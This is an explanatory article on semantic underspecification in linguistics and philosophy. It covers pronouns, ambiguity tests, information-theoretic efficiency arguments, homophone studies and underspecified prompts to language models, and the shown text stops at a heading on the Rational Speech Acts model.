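# Semantic Underspecification in Language and in Communication Between People and AI Systems

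## What semantic underspecification is

A linguistic signal is semantically underspecified when it conveys only part of the information a hearer needs to understand the message. For example, "They put the flowers there" does not specify which flowers were moved, where they were put, or who moved them. It could have been one person or several, since English speakers use "they" for both. The sentence also leaves open whether the speaker is reporting a single event or a habit, because "put" has the same form in the present and the past.

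Hearers rarely notice any of this. *Dealing with Semantic Underspecification in Multimodal NLP* (Pezzelle, 2023) describes how a hearer might work out the message. The hearer knows that flowers go into vases, looks where the speaker nodded, sees a vase of tulips on the windowsill and infers that this is the place the speaker means. The hearer relies on context, which is everything beyond the words that helps to interpret them: earlier talk, the visible scene, shared knowledge and conventions. Some of the context is common ground, meaning that the parties know it and take each other to know it. The nod, for example, is common ground only if the hearer saw it and the speaker knows that.

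The speaker could have been more specific. In Pezzelle's longer version, the flowers are put in the light blue vase on the windowsill at the end of the hallway. A hearer who knows which hallway is meant can tell where the flowers are, but still not who put them there or when. Specification comes in degrees. Someone waiting for a bus may be called "an elderly lady", "a woman", "a person" or "they", and with each less specific term the hearer has to get more from the scene.

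Phonologists also use the word "underspecification" for descriptions of speech sounds that leave out predictable features. Machine-learning engineers use it for training data and procedures that do not determine how a model will behave on new cases.

### Where the gaps come from

Pronouns are the clearest source of semantic underspecification. The philosopher Harris points out in *Semantics without semantic content* that "he" indicates that the speaker means a male, but not which one. "Here" can mean a free table at a café or the institution where the speaker works, and "now" can mean anything from this second to this decade. Tense usually indicates only whether an event comes before or after the moment of speech. Someone who says "I've had breakfast" at ten in the morning means today's breakfast, though the sentence would also be true of a person who last ate breakfast years ago.

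Quantifiers, words such as "many", "few" and "every", leave the hearer to work out what standard applies and which group the speaker means. Forty guests are many at a dinner but few in a stadium. "Everyone was accepted to the conference" means everyone in some group of applicants, not all of humanity.

In other cases, part of the sentence is missing. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle, 2024) uses the example "Don't spend too much", which lacks an object. The paper's fuller version adds "cash", but in another conversation the missing word could be "time". English compounds also let a speaker put two nouns side by side without stating how they relate, so a "math problem" may be a problem in mathematics or a person's trouble understanding mathematics.

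A sentence can also be unclear about attachment, meaning which part of the sentence a phrase modifies. In "Andrei looked at the green bag with a telescope", "with a telescope" may describe how Andrei looked or which bag he looked at. Nothing is missing from the sentence, but its grammar allows two readings, or complete interpretations, and the hearer has to choose one. This differs from working out which place "there" refers to, and linguists have tried to classify cases by this difference.

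### Egg's four types

The most widely used classification, from the handbook chapter *Semantic underspecification* (Egg, 2009), sorts expressions with several readings into four types. The type depends on whether one syntactic structure can serve for all the readings, and whether the readings all contain the same semantic material, that is, the same component meanings.

| One syntactic structure? | Same component meanings? | Example | Readings |
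|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Every woman loves a man | Each woman loves some man or other; there is one man whom all the women love |
| No | Yes | Max strangled the man with the tie | The victim wore the tie; Max used the tie to strangle him |
| Yes | No | math problem | A problem in mathematics; trouble with understanding mathematics |
| No | No | We saw her duck | We saw a bird of hers; we saw her lower her head |

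The sentence about women and men is the showpiece of the literature. Logical notation makes it easy to see why the answer to both questions is yes (read ∀x as "for every x" and ∃y as "there is a y such that"):

∀x (woman(x) → ∃y (man(y) ∧ love(x, y)))

∃y (man(y) ∧ ∀x (woman(x) → love(x, y)))

Both lines contain a piece about women, a piece about a man and the relation of loving. They differ only in the order of the first two pieces, which determines the scope of each, meaning the stretch of the formula it governs. Scope can also vary inside a word. A "beautiful dancer" may be a beautiful person who dances or a person who dances beautifully, depending on whether the adjective applies to the whole noun or just to the "dance" in it.

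In the strangling example, the parts of meaning stay the same, but the two readings need different sentence diagrams. "With the tie" attaches to "the man" in one and to the verb phrase in the other. In "We saw her duck", both the parts of meaning and the diagram change, since "her" switches from possessive to object and "duck" from noun to verb. Egg regards such examples as marginal and often humorous.

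"Math problem" is an example of a much larger and more varied group, in which the structure stays the same but each reading adds something the others lack. For "math problem", that is a particular relation between the two nouns. Egg also includes words with several senses, pronouns and other pointing words whose referent is unsettled, sentences like "The lawyers hired a secretary" (together, or one each), and messages that lost a part in transmission. "They put the flowers there" belongs to this group, as does most of what makes ordinary talk incomplete, yet semanticists have given the group less attention than sentences about every woman and some man. Egg's explanation is that a theorist can state exactly which readings exist when they only rearrange the same pieces. If the readings differ in content, the theorist can state what they share, but must look to other sources of knowledge for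 what might fill the gap.

"Underspecification" has a narrower sense in Egg's chapter than in Pezzelle's paper. Egg uses it for a technique in which the linguist deliberately leaves information out of a description so that one representation covers several readings. The four types are kinds of ambiguity to which a linguist might apply the technique. When Wildenburg and colleagues built DUST, a dataset for testing language models, they treated the four as types of underspecification itself. They also assigned homonyms such as "bank" to the type where both answers are no, while Egg discusses homonyms together with "math problem". Egg's placement fits Egg's own two questions better, because "He walked to the bank" has the same structure whether the man reached a river or a lender. Wildenburg and colleagues also note that the structure is the same, and in any case their dataset omits the type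 to which they assign homonyms.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and generality

A word or sentence is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct readings. A word is vague if there is no sharp boundary to what it applies to. A word can be one without obviously being the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives "bat" as an example of an ambiguous word that is not obviously vague, and "bald" as a vague word that is not obviously ambiguous. Vagueness also differs from the missing information in a sentence like "It's raining", which does not name a place. Belleri, in the philosophy doctoral thesis *Semantic Under-determinacy, Content and Context*, imagines so few scattered drops falling that no one can decide whether they amount to rain. A hearer must already know which town the speaker means to face this difficulty, and knowing the town does not make "rain" any less vague.

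Generality is harder to distinguish from underspecification. "Aunt" has a single meaning, a parent's sister, which covers both a mother's sister and a father's sister. The encyclopedia groups generality with underspecification, which is reasonable for a theory of word meaning but too broad for communication. Every noun leaves something unspecified, as "human" does body weight, so every sentence would count as underspecified in countless respects that nobody cares about. The definition at the start of this section avoids this problem by referring to the message. "I'm visiting my aunt" is underspecified if the speaker means a particular aunt and expects the hearer to know which, but not if the speaker means only what the sentence says, because the hearer then has nothing left to recover.

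An expression that fits two different situations may have two meanings, or one general meaning that covers both. "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State" fits a sister who is older or younger than the speaker, newly appointed or long in office, left-handed or right-handed, and it would be absurd to give the sentence a separate meaning for each. The example comes from *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them* (Zwicky and Sadock, 1975), which remains the standard source on how to tell the two cases apart. The paper describes several tests, including identity tests, which use the way English lets speakers merge two sentences that share some words.

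Take "Morton tossed down his lunch". Morton may have bolted the food or thrown it to the ground. "Oliver tossed down his lunch" allows the same two possibilities. Now merge them: "Morton and Oliver tossed down their lunches." Merging requires the shared words to have the same meaning and structure for both men. If "tossed down" had one general meaning that covered eating and throwing alike, the merged sentence would fit four situations:

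- both men ate;
- both men threw;
- Morton ate and Oliver threw;
- Morton threw and Oliver ate.

English speakers accept the two matching situations but hear the two crossed ones only as a joke, so Zwicky and Sadock conclude that "tossed down" is ambiguous.

By contrast, "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State and a prominent composer" leaves open whether her office and her fame are each old or new. Crossed situations are acceptable here. She can have held the office for years and owe her fame to a concerto that came out last week. The sentence has one meaning on this point, and that meaning doesn't specify when she gained either distinction.

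The test errs in both directions. "Dog" can mean any canine or only a male one, which is why "That dog isn't a dog; it's a bitch" makes sense. But "I saw a dog, and so did Harold" can't reveal this ambiguity, because the broader meaning fits whatever pair of animals the two people saw. Zwicky and Sadock accept that when one meaning includes the other, their test always indicates a single unspecified meaning. Egg's main example has the same problem, because if there is one man whom all the women love, then each woman loves some man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Pietroski and Hornstein have asked whether a sentence of the same form has two readings at all.

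The merging test also gives false positives. Pointing words such as "that" tend to fail it, although few theorists consider them ambiguous. Small changes of wording can also change the result: "Judy's dissertation is thought provoking and yellowed with age" sounds like a pun, but "still thought provoking although yellowed with age" does not. According to Moldovan, Viebahn argued in 2018 that such tests are unreliable for polysemy, where a word has several related senses. The test is best at separating largely unrelated senses, which speakers can usually tell apart without it.

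Scholars disagree about whether ambiguity is a kind of underspecification. For Zwicky and Sadock, the two exclude each other, and the purpose of testing is to find out which one is present. Zwicky (2023), in *A reply to Martin on ambiguity*, still says this part of his work concerns the distinction between ambiguity and underspecification. Wildenburg and colleagues hold that all ambiguous sentences are underspecified, because a hearer needs information from outside the words to choose between the readings. On this view, ambiguity is a special case of underspecification. Belleri likewise lists ambiguity as a source of underspecification, along with vagueness and context dependence.

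The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they apply "underspecification" to different things. Zwicky and Sadock ask how many meanings the language assigns to an expression, while Wildenburg and colleagues ask whether the words give the hearer enough information. A sentence with two meanings can also leave its hearer short of information, so ambiguity counts as underspecification if the definition is based on what the hearer needs.

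The distinction is still worth keeping, because an ambiguous word gives the hearer a few meanings to choose from and "there" does not. Belleri argues this with the example "Jill is ready", where Jill may be ready for an exam, a party, or indefinitely many other things. An ambiguous word has a definite number of meanings, since people have to learn and remember them, and nobody could have learned a separate meaning of "ready" for every possible purpose.

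### Does a sentence fix its own truth conditions?

Some philosophers draw a more radical conclusion from examples like Jill's. Belleri's thesis opens with the claim, which she calls the Under-Specification Thesis, that in many cases the meaning of a sentence fails to specify its truth conditions, the conditions in which an utterance of it is true or false. This contradicts one long-standing view, on which words and grammar determine truth conditions, with a little help from context for words like "I" and "today". For example, "It's raining" is true in a conversation about Paris, where rain is falling, and false in a conversation about Venice, where the sun is out, but the sentence contains no "here" to explain the difference.

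An example from the philosopher Charles Travis is harder to explain away. Pia paints the red leaves of her Japanese maple green. She speaks truly when she tells a photographer looking for green things, "The leaves are green", but falsely when she then says the same to a botanist interested in natural colour, even though neither the leaves nor the paint has changed.

Belleri limits the claim to what she calls deep cases, in which she argues that the sentence has no complete literal content. Sentences about being ready or about rain are deep cases because a person must be ready for something and rain must fall somewhere. In shallow cases, the sentence has a complete literal content, but speakers tend to mean more than that. For example, "I've had breakfast" literally means that the speaker has had breakfast at least once.

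Semantic minimalists reject this. On their view, as described in *Semantic content and utterance context* (Borg and Fisher, 2021), every well-formed declarative sentence expresses a complete content with fixed truth conditions once context has resolved its ambiguities and supplied values for a small set of openly context-dependent expressions. Borg and Fisher's test case is "I was set free", from a speech J. K. Rowling gave at Harvard, which leaves open what she was freed from. One minimalist reply is that the sentence means "I was set free from something", which is thin but complete. Cappelen and Lepore concede less. They hold that the content is complete without that addition, and no more problematic than the contents of sentences that nobody questions. Rowling meant that she was freed from the fear of failure, but minimalists can treat this as part of what she communicated in her speech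 act, not as part of the sentence's meaning.

Belleri objects to the "something" version because, even if "ready for something" is a complete content, neither the words in "Jill is ready" nor the way they combine contributes "for something". That reading would also make the remark about sunny Venice true, since it is nearly always raining somewhere. A minimalist can accept this and say that people who call the remark false are judging what the speaker conveyed, but this raises the question of what the minimal content is for. Borg and Fisher press the question with another line from the speech, "I still had a daughter whom I adored", whose minimal content would be true even if Rowling had kidnapped someone else's daughter. The minimalists' best answer is that people fall back on such contents when communication goes wrong, and that others can hold a speaker strictly to them.

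Harris instead argues that the meaning of a sentence is a partial constraint on what a speaker can use it to say, not a content of any sort. "He" restricts the options to males, and "It's raining" restricts them to claims about rain. The hearer works out the rest of what is said by reasoning about the speaker. This account fits the examples well and removes the need to invent an unspoken "somewhere".

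The debate matters less to the hearer than its heat suggests. On either view, someone who hears "Jill is ready" has to work out what Jill is ready for, because the words alone don't convey the speaker's message. Minimalists and their opponents disagree about whether this work completes the sentence's content or adds to content that was already complete.

### From sentences to requests

People comply with a request or fail to, rather than judging it true or false, and they can often comply in more than one way. Suppose a manager puts a document on a colleague's desk and says "Summarise the report". The sentence has one reading, and it is clear which report the manager means. But a page for the board and three lines for a busy engineer would both be summaries of it. The request leaves length, audience and purpose open, so the colleague could follow it exactly and still write the wrong summary.

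An underspecified request is a question or instruction that, even with the available context, leaves open which of several results the user wants. A request can be underspecified even if the sentence expressing it is not, and the reverse is also possible. "Put it there", said while pointing at the shelf, is a heavily underspecified sentence but a definite request, whereas "Summarise the report" is a more definite sentence but an underspecified request. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "I ordered filet mignon" does not specify whether the meat should arrive cooked or raw. The phrase means the same in a restaurant and at a butcher's, but the setting determines which is expected, so a diner who gets the meat raw will protest that this is not what the order meant, while a butcher's customer will not.

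People now make many of their requests to software that shares much less of their setting than a waiter does. A language model is a system trained to predict text. It assigns probabilities to possible continuations and can generate answers. A prompt is the text that a user or application developer gives to a language model. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in a series of actions, using tools such as search, files or code.

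*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt as underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible". In one example, a developer's prompt for a travel assistant sets out the task and a friendly tone, rules out handling bookings and tells the model to clarify ambiguous preferences, but does not mention visas or the weather. When a user asks for a seven-day trip to China in July, the model can follow the prompt whether or not it includes a visa reminder in the itinerary. Without the reminder, the traveller may arrive at the border without the right papers.

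This resembles the linguistic definition in that the words permit several results, but the two definitions differ in what counts as missing. Linguists compare a sentence with a message the speaker already has in mind. The person who says "They put the flowers there" knows where the flowers are. Yang and colleagues compare a prompt with requirements, which the developer may not have thought of until their absence causes trouble. A developer who never considered visas has no intended message about them for a model to infer, however good the model is at guessing what people mean.

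The two definitions also differ in how many times the words have to work. A remark about flowers has to work only once. The same is usually true of a user's own prompt, which Yang and colleagues count as a success as soon as one reply satisfies the user. A developer's prompt has to work for thousands of strangers, and what is essential varies among them. A visa reminder, for example, matters for a trip abroad but is clutter for a weekend at home.

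A system can handle any such gap by adopting a default reading, which is the interpretation that a person or system uses when the context doesn't settle the meaning. It can also ask the user a clarifying question before answering or acting. Asking the manager makes sense, because the manager knows who will read the summary. Asking helps the travel assistant less, because the developer is not in the conversation and the user may not know that the trip requires a visa.

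## Why speakers leave so much unsaid

A speaker who says "They put the flowers there" could name the people, the vase and the windowsill, but people are seldom that explicit. Noam Chomsky argued in 2002 that language is poorly designed for preventing misunderstanding, because of properties such as ambiguity, and that its use for communication may be a side effect. The main opposing view is that leaving information out makes communication more efficient, because the hearer can usually infer it from context with little effort.

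### Least effort

The linguist George Kingsley Zipf argued in 1949 that people try to minimise effort, which gives speakers and hearers opposite interests. Speakers would ideally use a single word for everything, while hearers would ideally have a separate word for each meaning. *The communicative function of ambiguity in language* (Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson, 2011) illustrates the speaker's ideal with the word "ba", which means that the accordion box is too small, that it will rain next Wednesday, and everything else. Zipf expected real vocabularies to fall between these extremes. He also predicted that a word's number of meanings would grow with the square root of its frequency, so a word used a hundred times as often as another should have ten times as many meanings.

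A language whose only word was "ba" would not really suit speakers either. Wasow, Perfors and Beaver pointed out in 2005 that a speaker whom nobody understands has to spend effort on explaining. Piantadosi and colleagues therefore describe the trade-off as one between clarity and ease. Pilots say "Bravo" and "Delta", which take longer to say than "B" and "D" but are harder to confuse over a bad radio. Pronouns such as "she" are easier to produce than fuller descriptions but less clear.

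In 2000, the linguist Stephen Levinson gave a reason for speakers to leave things out: "inference is cheap, articulation expensive". Saying something takes time and planning, whereas hearers quickly work out intentions from what they know about people and the world. If that is right, a speaker who spells out what the hearer would have inferred anyway wastes effort.

### The entropy calculation

Piantadosi and colleagues turn this into mathematics with Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain a hearer is about the speaker's meaning. If M is the set of possible meanings and P(m) is the probability that the speaker intends m, then

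H(M) = −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m)

The result is in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Suppose the flowers may be in any of four places: on the windowsill or the piano in the living room, or on the table or the shelf in the kitchen. If all four are equally likely,

H(M) = −4 × ¼ × log₂ ¼ = 2 bits

and the speaker needs two binary digits to identify the place: 00, 01, 10 or 11. Now suppose that the two people are together in one of the rooms, and both know that the speaker means a place in that room. This context rules out two places and leaves two, each with probability ½, so one digit is enough. The entropy of the meaning given the context, H(M|C), is the average over possible contexts. If the two people are equally likely to be in either room,

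H(M|C) = Σ P(c) H(M|C = c) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit

Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy of what it encodes without risking errors. If both parties know the context C, the bound for conveying a meaning M is the conditional entropy H(M|C). This is never more than H(M), the entropy without the context, and it is smaller whenever the context carries any information about the meaning. These comparisons hold on average, and a particular context can still make a hearer less certain. For example, a hearer who knows that someone nearly always puts flowers on the windowsill may be less sure where the flowers will go while painters are working on the window.

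The one-digit code is ambiguous because 0 means the windowsill in the living room and the table in the kitchen. An outsider who doesn't know which room is meant can't interpret it, but the two people talking never confuse the places. Piantadosi and colleagues conclude that any efficient communication system will look ambiguous to someone who examines its signals out of context. The argument applies at least as well to "there" as to an ambiguous word like "bank".

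Its main assumption is that speaker and hearer have similar expectations and use the context in the same way. If the speaker is thinking of the kitchen and the hearer of the living room, the signal 0 sends the hearer to the wrong place, and neither notices. This is why common ground matters, rather than just any nearby information.

The argument also does not show that every ambiguous code is efficient. Efficient codes leave out what the context supplies, but a code can also leave out things the context does not supply, which makes it ambiguous and inefficient. *Ambiguity in language networks* (2014) adds that the result does not imply that human languages must be ambiguous. Piantadosi and colleagues consider this part of their theory hard to test, because it predicts only that ambiguity will exist, which was already known.

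Simulations can at least show how context lets speakers say less. In *The role of pragmatic mechanisms in referential communication and categorization*, artificial agents developed their own code for referring to concepts. When the speaking agents could use the context, they sent shorter messages that left out some of a concept's attributes. The same message then stood for several concepts, but performance did not drop.

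### Do languages reuse their easiest words?

To get a testable prediction, Piantadosi and colleagues also assume that some words take less effort than others. If two meanings rarely come up in the same conversation, such as a run in baseball and a run in a pair of tights, and one has an easy word while the other has a hard one, people can save effort by using the easy word for both. The second meaning then takes less effort to express, and the first takes no more than before. Words that are short, frequent and easy to pronounce should therefore have more meanings, provided that hearers can easily tell the meanings apart.

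The three researchers tested this with CELEX, a database of English, German and Dutch words. For each of 65,417 English pronunciations, and several times as many in the other two languages, they counted how many distinct words share it, as "we" and "wee" do. They also measured each pronunciation's length in syllables, its frequency in text, and how typical its sequence of sounds is of the language. For example, "blick" could be an English word, but "bnick" could not. A regression estimated the effect of each property while holding the others constant. They ran similar tests on how many senses each English word has and how many words each syllable appears in.

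| What they counted | More for shorter forms? | More for more frequent forms? | More for forms with typical sounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words sharing a pronunciation, in three languages | Yes | Yes | German and Dutch, but not English |
| Senses of English nouns, verbs and adjectives | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Words containing a syllable, in three languages | English and Dutch; the reverse in German | Yes | Yes |

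Most of the results fit the prediction. The effect of syllable length is the weakest, since it was independent of frequency only in English. The effect of frequency is also hard to interpret, because a word with more meanings can be used on more occasions. Piantadosi and colleagues reply that this would make frequency rise in proportion to the number of meanings, which is not the pattern they found. They end by asking what theory other than efficiency could explain such results.

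One answer is chance. There are far fewer possible short words than long ones, so two words that arise independently are more likely to sound the same if both are short. The same goes for words built from common sound sequences. In *Why do human languages have homophones?*, Trott and Bergen (2020) estimated how many homophones, or words that sound the same but have different meanings, a language would have if nothing favoured or discouraged them. They trained a statistical model on the sound sequences of English, Dutch, German, French and Japanese, and used it to generate ten artificial vocabularies for each language, with the same mix of word lengths as the real one.

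Homophones were concentrated among short, typical words even more in the artificial vocabularies than in the real ones. Trott reports, in a post with the same title as the study, that some forms in artificial Dutch had more than 100 homophones, while forms in real Dutch have three or four at most. The pattern that Piantadosi and colleagues found would therefore have arisen without any pressure to reuse easy words, and there may even be a pressure against giving one form many unrelated meanings.

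The evidence for that second conclusion is shakier. In *On Homophony and Rényi Entropy*, Pimentel, Meister and colleagues (2021) objected that the statistical model, which predicts each sound from the few before it, had partly memorised the real words. It would then generate those words repeatedly, and each repetition would count as a homophone. They measured homophony with the collision entropy, −log₂ Σ P(w)², which expresses in bits how unlikely it is that two words drawn at random have the same form. In real English, about one pair in 33,000 matches. The kind of model Trott and Bergen used gives one in 15,000, which suggests a strong pressure against homophones. A neural network that predicts unseen words much better gives one in 28,000, so most of the difference disappears. But real Dutch has more homophones than the better model predicts. Pimentel and colleagues find no clear pressure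 for or against homophones.

Trott and Bergen (2022), in *Languages are efficient, but for whom?*, returned to the question with a different design that kept each language's real word forms but redistributed the meanings. A form's expected share of meanings depended only on its length and how typical its sounds are. For example, the pronunciation shared by "steak" and "stake" would get about 6.9 of the 7,706 meanings that English one-syllable words have, but it actually has three. Across English, Dutch, German, French, Japanese and Mandarin, the more frequent a form was, the further its number of homophones fell below expectation. Frequent words have more homophones than rare words, as Zipf said, but fewer than their length and sounds alone would predict. The result held when a neural network of the type Pimentel and colleagues recommend replaced the original model. Trott and Bergen take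 this to mean that the hearer's interest in avoiding constant disambiguation outweighs the speaker's interest in reusing easy words, though their six languages come from only three families.

These findings undercut the claim that homophones show a drive to reuse easy words. They are compatible with efficiency in general, since sparing hearers effort is also efficient. They also don't affect the entropy calculation, which concerns how much a signal has to convey rather than which sounds convey it. Homophones are a small part of what speakers leave open. Pimentel and colleagues cite estimates that they make up about 4 per cent of words in an average language and 7.4 per cent in English.

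*Why do both birds and planes have wings?* (2026), a press release from Pompeu Fabra University, describes a larger study by Brochhagen and colleagues that looks more directly at the role of context. They analysed 25,138 cases, from 1,995 languages in 193 families, in which a language has one word for two concepts, as Quechua has "shimi" for both "mouth" and "word". Languages tend to have separate words for concepts that come up in the same situations, such as tables and chairs, and to use the same word for concepts that context makes easy to tell apart. A common compromise is to have two words that share a part, such as "grandfather" and "grandmother". One would expect this pattern if people reuse words where confusion is unlikely, and it supports the efficiency argument better than counts of homophones do.

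### How well speakers judge what to leave out

Omission is efficient only if speakers leave out what the hearer can recover and include the rest. Experiments suggest that they do this imperfectly. In a 2005 study by Ferreira, Slevc and Rogers, described by Piantadosi and colleagues, speakers often said "small bat" when a larger bat of the same kind was in view, but were much less likely to say "baseball bat" when the other bat was the animal. Speakers are also about as likely to drop optional words, such as "who were" in "the astronauts who were selected", when the omission would briefly mislead the hearer as when it would not. Ferreira argued in 2008 that the mental processes that produce speech work largely to reduce the speaker's own effort.

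Piantadosi and colleagues see this as support for their view that speakers don't bother to prevent ambiguity because context nearly always resolves it. Ferrell and Rohde, in *Seeing the moose with binoculars*, reply that much of the evidence comes from sentences that delay hearers but don't ultimately mislead them. They had 80 people listen to a short story containing sentences such as "Zainab saw the moose with binoculars", with a cartoon that showed who had the binoculars. The participants then retold the story to someone who had not seen the cartoon. They removed the ambiguity in 73.9 per cent of 245 cases, most often when it involved a pronoun. Some of these changes may have been accidental, because people rarely retell a story word for word. Still, *Do Speakers Avoid Ambiguities During Dialogue?* found some clarification that seemed deliberate when participants took turns giving and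 following instructions to move objects around a grid.

Speakers are worse at noticing when they have failed. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly had 40 speakers each read ambiguous sentences, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", to a listener while trying to convey one particular meaning. The speakers knew that the sentences were ambiguous, but when they thought the listener had understood, they were wrong 46 per cent of the time, as Schonwlad reports in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*. The listeners misunderstood 39 per cent of the sentences overall and were just as confident when they were wrong. People who knew the intended meaning but only overheard the exchange did not overestimate the speakers in this way. In *Communication and miscommunication*, Keysar attributes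 such failures to egocentric processes, meaning that people rely too much on their own point of view.

The high error rate is weak evidence about everyday talk, because the sentences came with no context and a listener who guessed between two readings would have been wrong half the time. The efficiency argument also implies that listeners will fail under these conditions. The overconfidence is a bigger problem for the argument, which depends on errors being rare or easy to repair, because people don't repair a misunderstanding that neither of them has noticed. Familiarity with a language may increase overconfidence. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italian speakers overestimated their understanding more when they listened to Spanish than when they listened to a variety of Chinese, because the closer language made them more confident. Nobody knows how often such errors happen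 in ordinary conversation. Piantadosi and colleagues think the harm is small enough to ignore as an approximation, but concede that Wasow and colleagues, who collected real cases, could not estimate their frequency.

Writers have more reason than speakers to be explicit, since they don't share a setting with their readers and can't see when a reader is confused, but they still leave gaps. In *SemEval-2022 Task 7*, Roth and colleagues (2022) used the revision history of wikiHow, a website of how-to guides that readers can edit, to collect sentences into which an editor had inserted missing information. They also had people judge alternative insertions, and some gaps had more than one plausible filler. Editors found these gaps worth filling, but the collection doesn't show how common gaps are in written instructions, because it excludes gaps that no editor filled and sentences that needed no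 repair.

### Leaving things out on purpose

Speakers sometimes leave things unsaid for reasons other than saving effort. Pezzelle notes that a speaker can use "they" to omit a person's gender. "They" is no shorter than "she", but it lets the speaker avoid revealing something private or guessing at something unknown. Speakers may also leave a request unsaid to be polite. A guest who wants the heater on might say "It's cold in here", which uses as many words as "Turn on the heater" but lets the host leave it off without having to refuse.

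Speakers also leave things open because they have not decided them. *Underspecification and Communication* (Buchanan, 2024) discusses a person who says "I ought to go to the Frankenthaler exhibit this week". The speaker may have settled on going tomorrow by taxi, but not on whether to go at seven or at eight. A more specific sentence would commit the speaker to a choice they have not made.

Occasionally a speaker intends two meanings at once. Piantadosi and colleagues repeat an example from Wasow and colleagues, in which a dinner guest says "Nothing is better than your cooking", which is both a compliment and an insult. They doubt that such cases can explain why ambiguity is so common, and they are surely right. The same objection doesn't apply to details the speaker hasn't decided, since most plans have some.

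### When there is no precise message to recover

Speakers sometimes communicate successfully without having a single precise content in mind. In *Précis of felicitous underspecification*, King (2024) contrasts words such as "those" with "I", whose fixed meaning is arguably enough to pick out the speaker in any context. In an example of King's that Buchanan discusses, two friends are watching surfers and one says, "Those guys are good." The speaker may have no intention that settles whether "those guys" are Abe, Bob, Cindy, Maria and Zeke, or the first four and Sid, but the friend still understands the remark. King uses the term "felicitous underspecification" for cases like this, where communication succeeds even though the words, the context and the speaker's intentions together leave several candidates.

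This is a problem for the common view that a speaker asserts one proposition and the hearer understands by recovering it. In Buchanan's example, Chet is getting ready for a party and tells Tim, "Every beer is in the bucket." He could mean that every beer they bought at the bodega is in the bucket in the backyard, or that every beer in the apartment is in the bucket next to the hot tub. A forgotten can in the apartment fridge would make the second claim false but not necessarily the first. Yet Chet can't reasonably expect Tim to settle on one of them, and Tim doesn't need to. Buchanan concludes that Chet's remark conveys a "cloud" of contents, none of which is the one he meant. In *Is there such a thing as felicitous underspecification?*, Speaks (2024) states the puzzle that such cases raise: if the words have no unique value in the context, it is unclear how they contribute to the conversation.

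The philosopher John MacFarlane tries to preserve the idea that an assertion has a single content by revising what a content is. He argues that an assertion can convey a plan for using words as well as a claim about the world. If two people already know Richard's height, "Richard is tall" can be a proposal to count anyone of that height as tall. MacFarlane thinks the same account applies to the surfer example.

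Buchanan replies with the sentence "I should smoke". The words alone express a plan that the speaker could fulfil by smoking notebook paper in a pipe, so that plan is far too weak to be what anyone means. The speaker's actual plan, with everything it includes and rules out, is too detailed for a hearer to recover. Many other contents lie between these two, and nothing singles out one of them. The objection is convincing, and it applies to any theory that requires the hearer to find exactly one content, whatever the theory takes contents to be.

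In felicitous underspecification, the listener still needs context, but only to find the right range of candidates, as Tim does when he interprets Chet. The entropy calculation can allow for this if the meanings in the set M differ only in ways the speaker wants to convey. The speaker on the beach is not trying to distinguish Zeke from Sid, so a signal that doesn't distinguish them loses none of the intended meaning.

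Whether it is harmless to leave something unsaid depends on what the hearer has to do. In MacFarlane's example, a chemist looks at a row of test tubes of different heights and tells her assistant, "Some of the tall test tubes contain hydrofluoric acid." This works as a general warning without an exact boundary for "tall". But if the assistant then has to move every tall tube to a fume cupboard, the two need to agree on which tubes count as tall.

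## How people fill in what was left unsaid

Bunt and Muskens (2008), in *Computing Meaning Volume 3*, mention an estimate that an ordinary sentence of average length can have several million meanings, because most words have more than one sense and can combine in more than one way. Context rules out most of these, and hearers may not need to choose one from the rest.

### What a hearer draws on

People often use the situation to work out what a speaker left unsaid. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, imagine a dinner guest who says "Pass the fish" when there are two fish dishes on the table. The host will probably pass the one on the host's side, because the guest has no reason to ask for a dish already within reach.

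Earlier conversation can change how a listener interprets a phrase. If everyone has just been praising the trout, "the fish" probably means the trout. It also lets people say less as a conversation goes on. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) describes experiments in which two people take turns identifying abstract shapes for each other. Over repeated rounds, the pair settles on a name for each shape, often a shortened form of the original description. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs published an experiment of this kind in 1986.

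Such names work because they are part of the pair's common ground. *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference* (Bergen, Levy and Goodman, 2015) uses a strict definition of common ground, in which both people must know something, know that they both know it, and so on without end, or at least for as many levels as their reasoning requires. Nobody checks every level, so people have to infer common ground from evidence. Clark distinguishes knowledge that two people can assume they share because they belong to the same community, such as the rules of football, from knowledge they share because they experienced something together, such as who came to last week's party.

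Conventions let even strangers leave things out. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about ability, but English speakers use it to ask for the salt, and a hearer who knows the convention doesn't have to infer the request each time.

Filling in what was left unsaid depends largely on speakers choosing their words with care. In his 1975 essay "Logic and Conversation", the philosopher Paul Grice argued that hearers assume speakers are cooperating. He spelled out this cooperative principle in four groups of maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs and no more (Quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear and brief (Manner). A hearer can then ask what the speaker must have meant for the remark to be cooperative.

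Take "Alex ate some of the cookies", which is strictly true even if Alex ate all of them. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, sets out the usual account of how a hearer gets from this sentence to "some but not all":

1. The speaker said "some", although "all" would have been relevant and more informative.
2. A speaker who knew that Alex ate all the cookies would have said so.
3. The speaker knows whether Alex ate them all.
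4. Therefore, Alex did not eat them all.

The conclusion depends on the premises. If the speaker left while Alex was still eating, the third premise fails, and the hearer learns nothing about the last few cookies. Also, in this form of the argument, the hearer either draws the conclusion or doesn't, but in experiments people vary in how likely they are to conclude that Alex left some cookies.

### The Rational Speech Acts model

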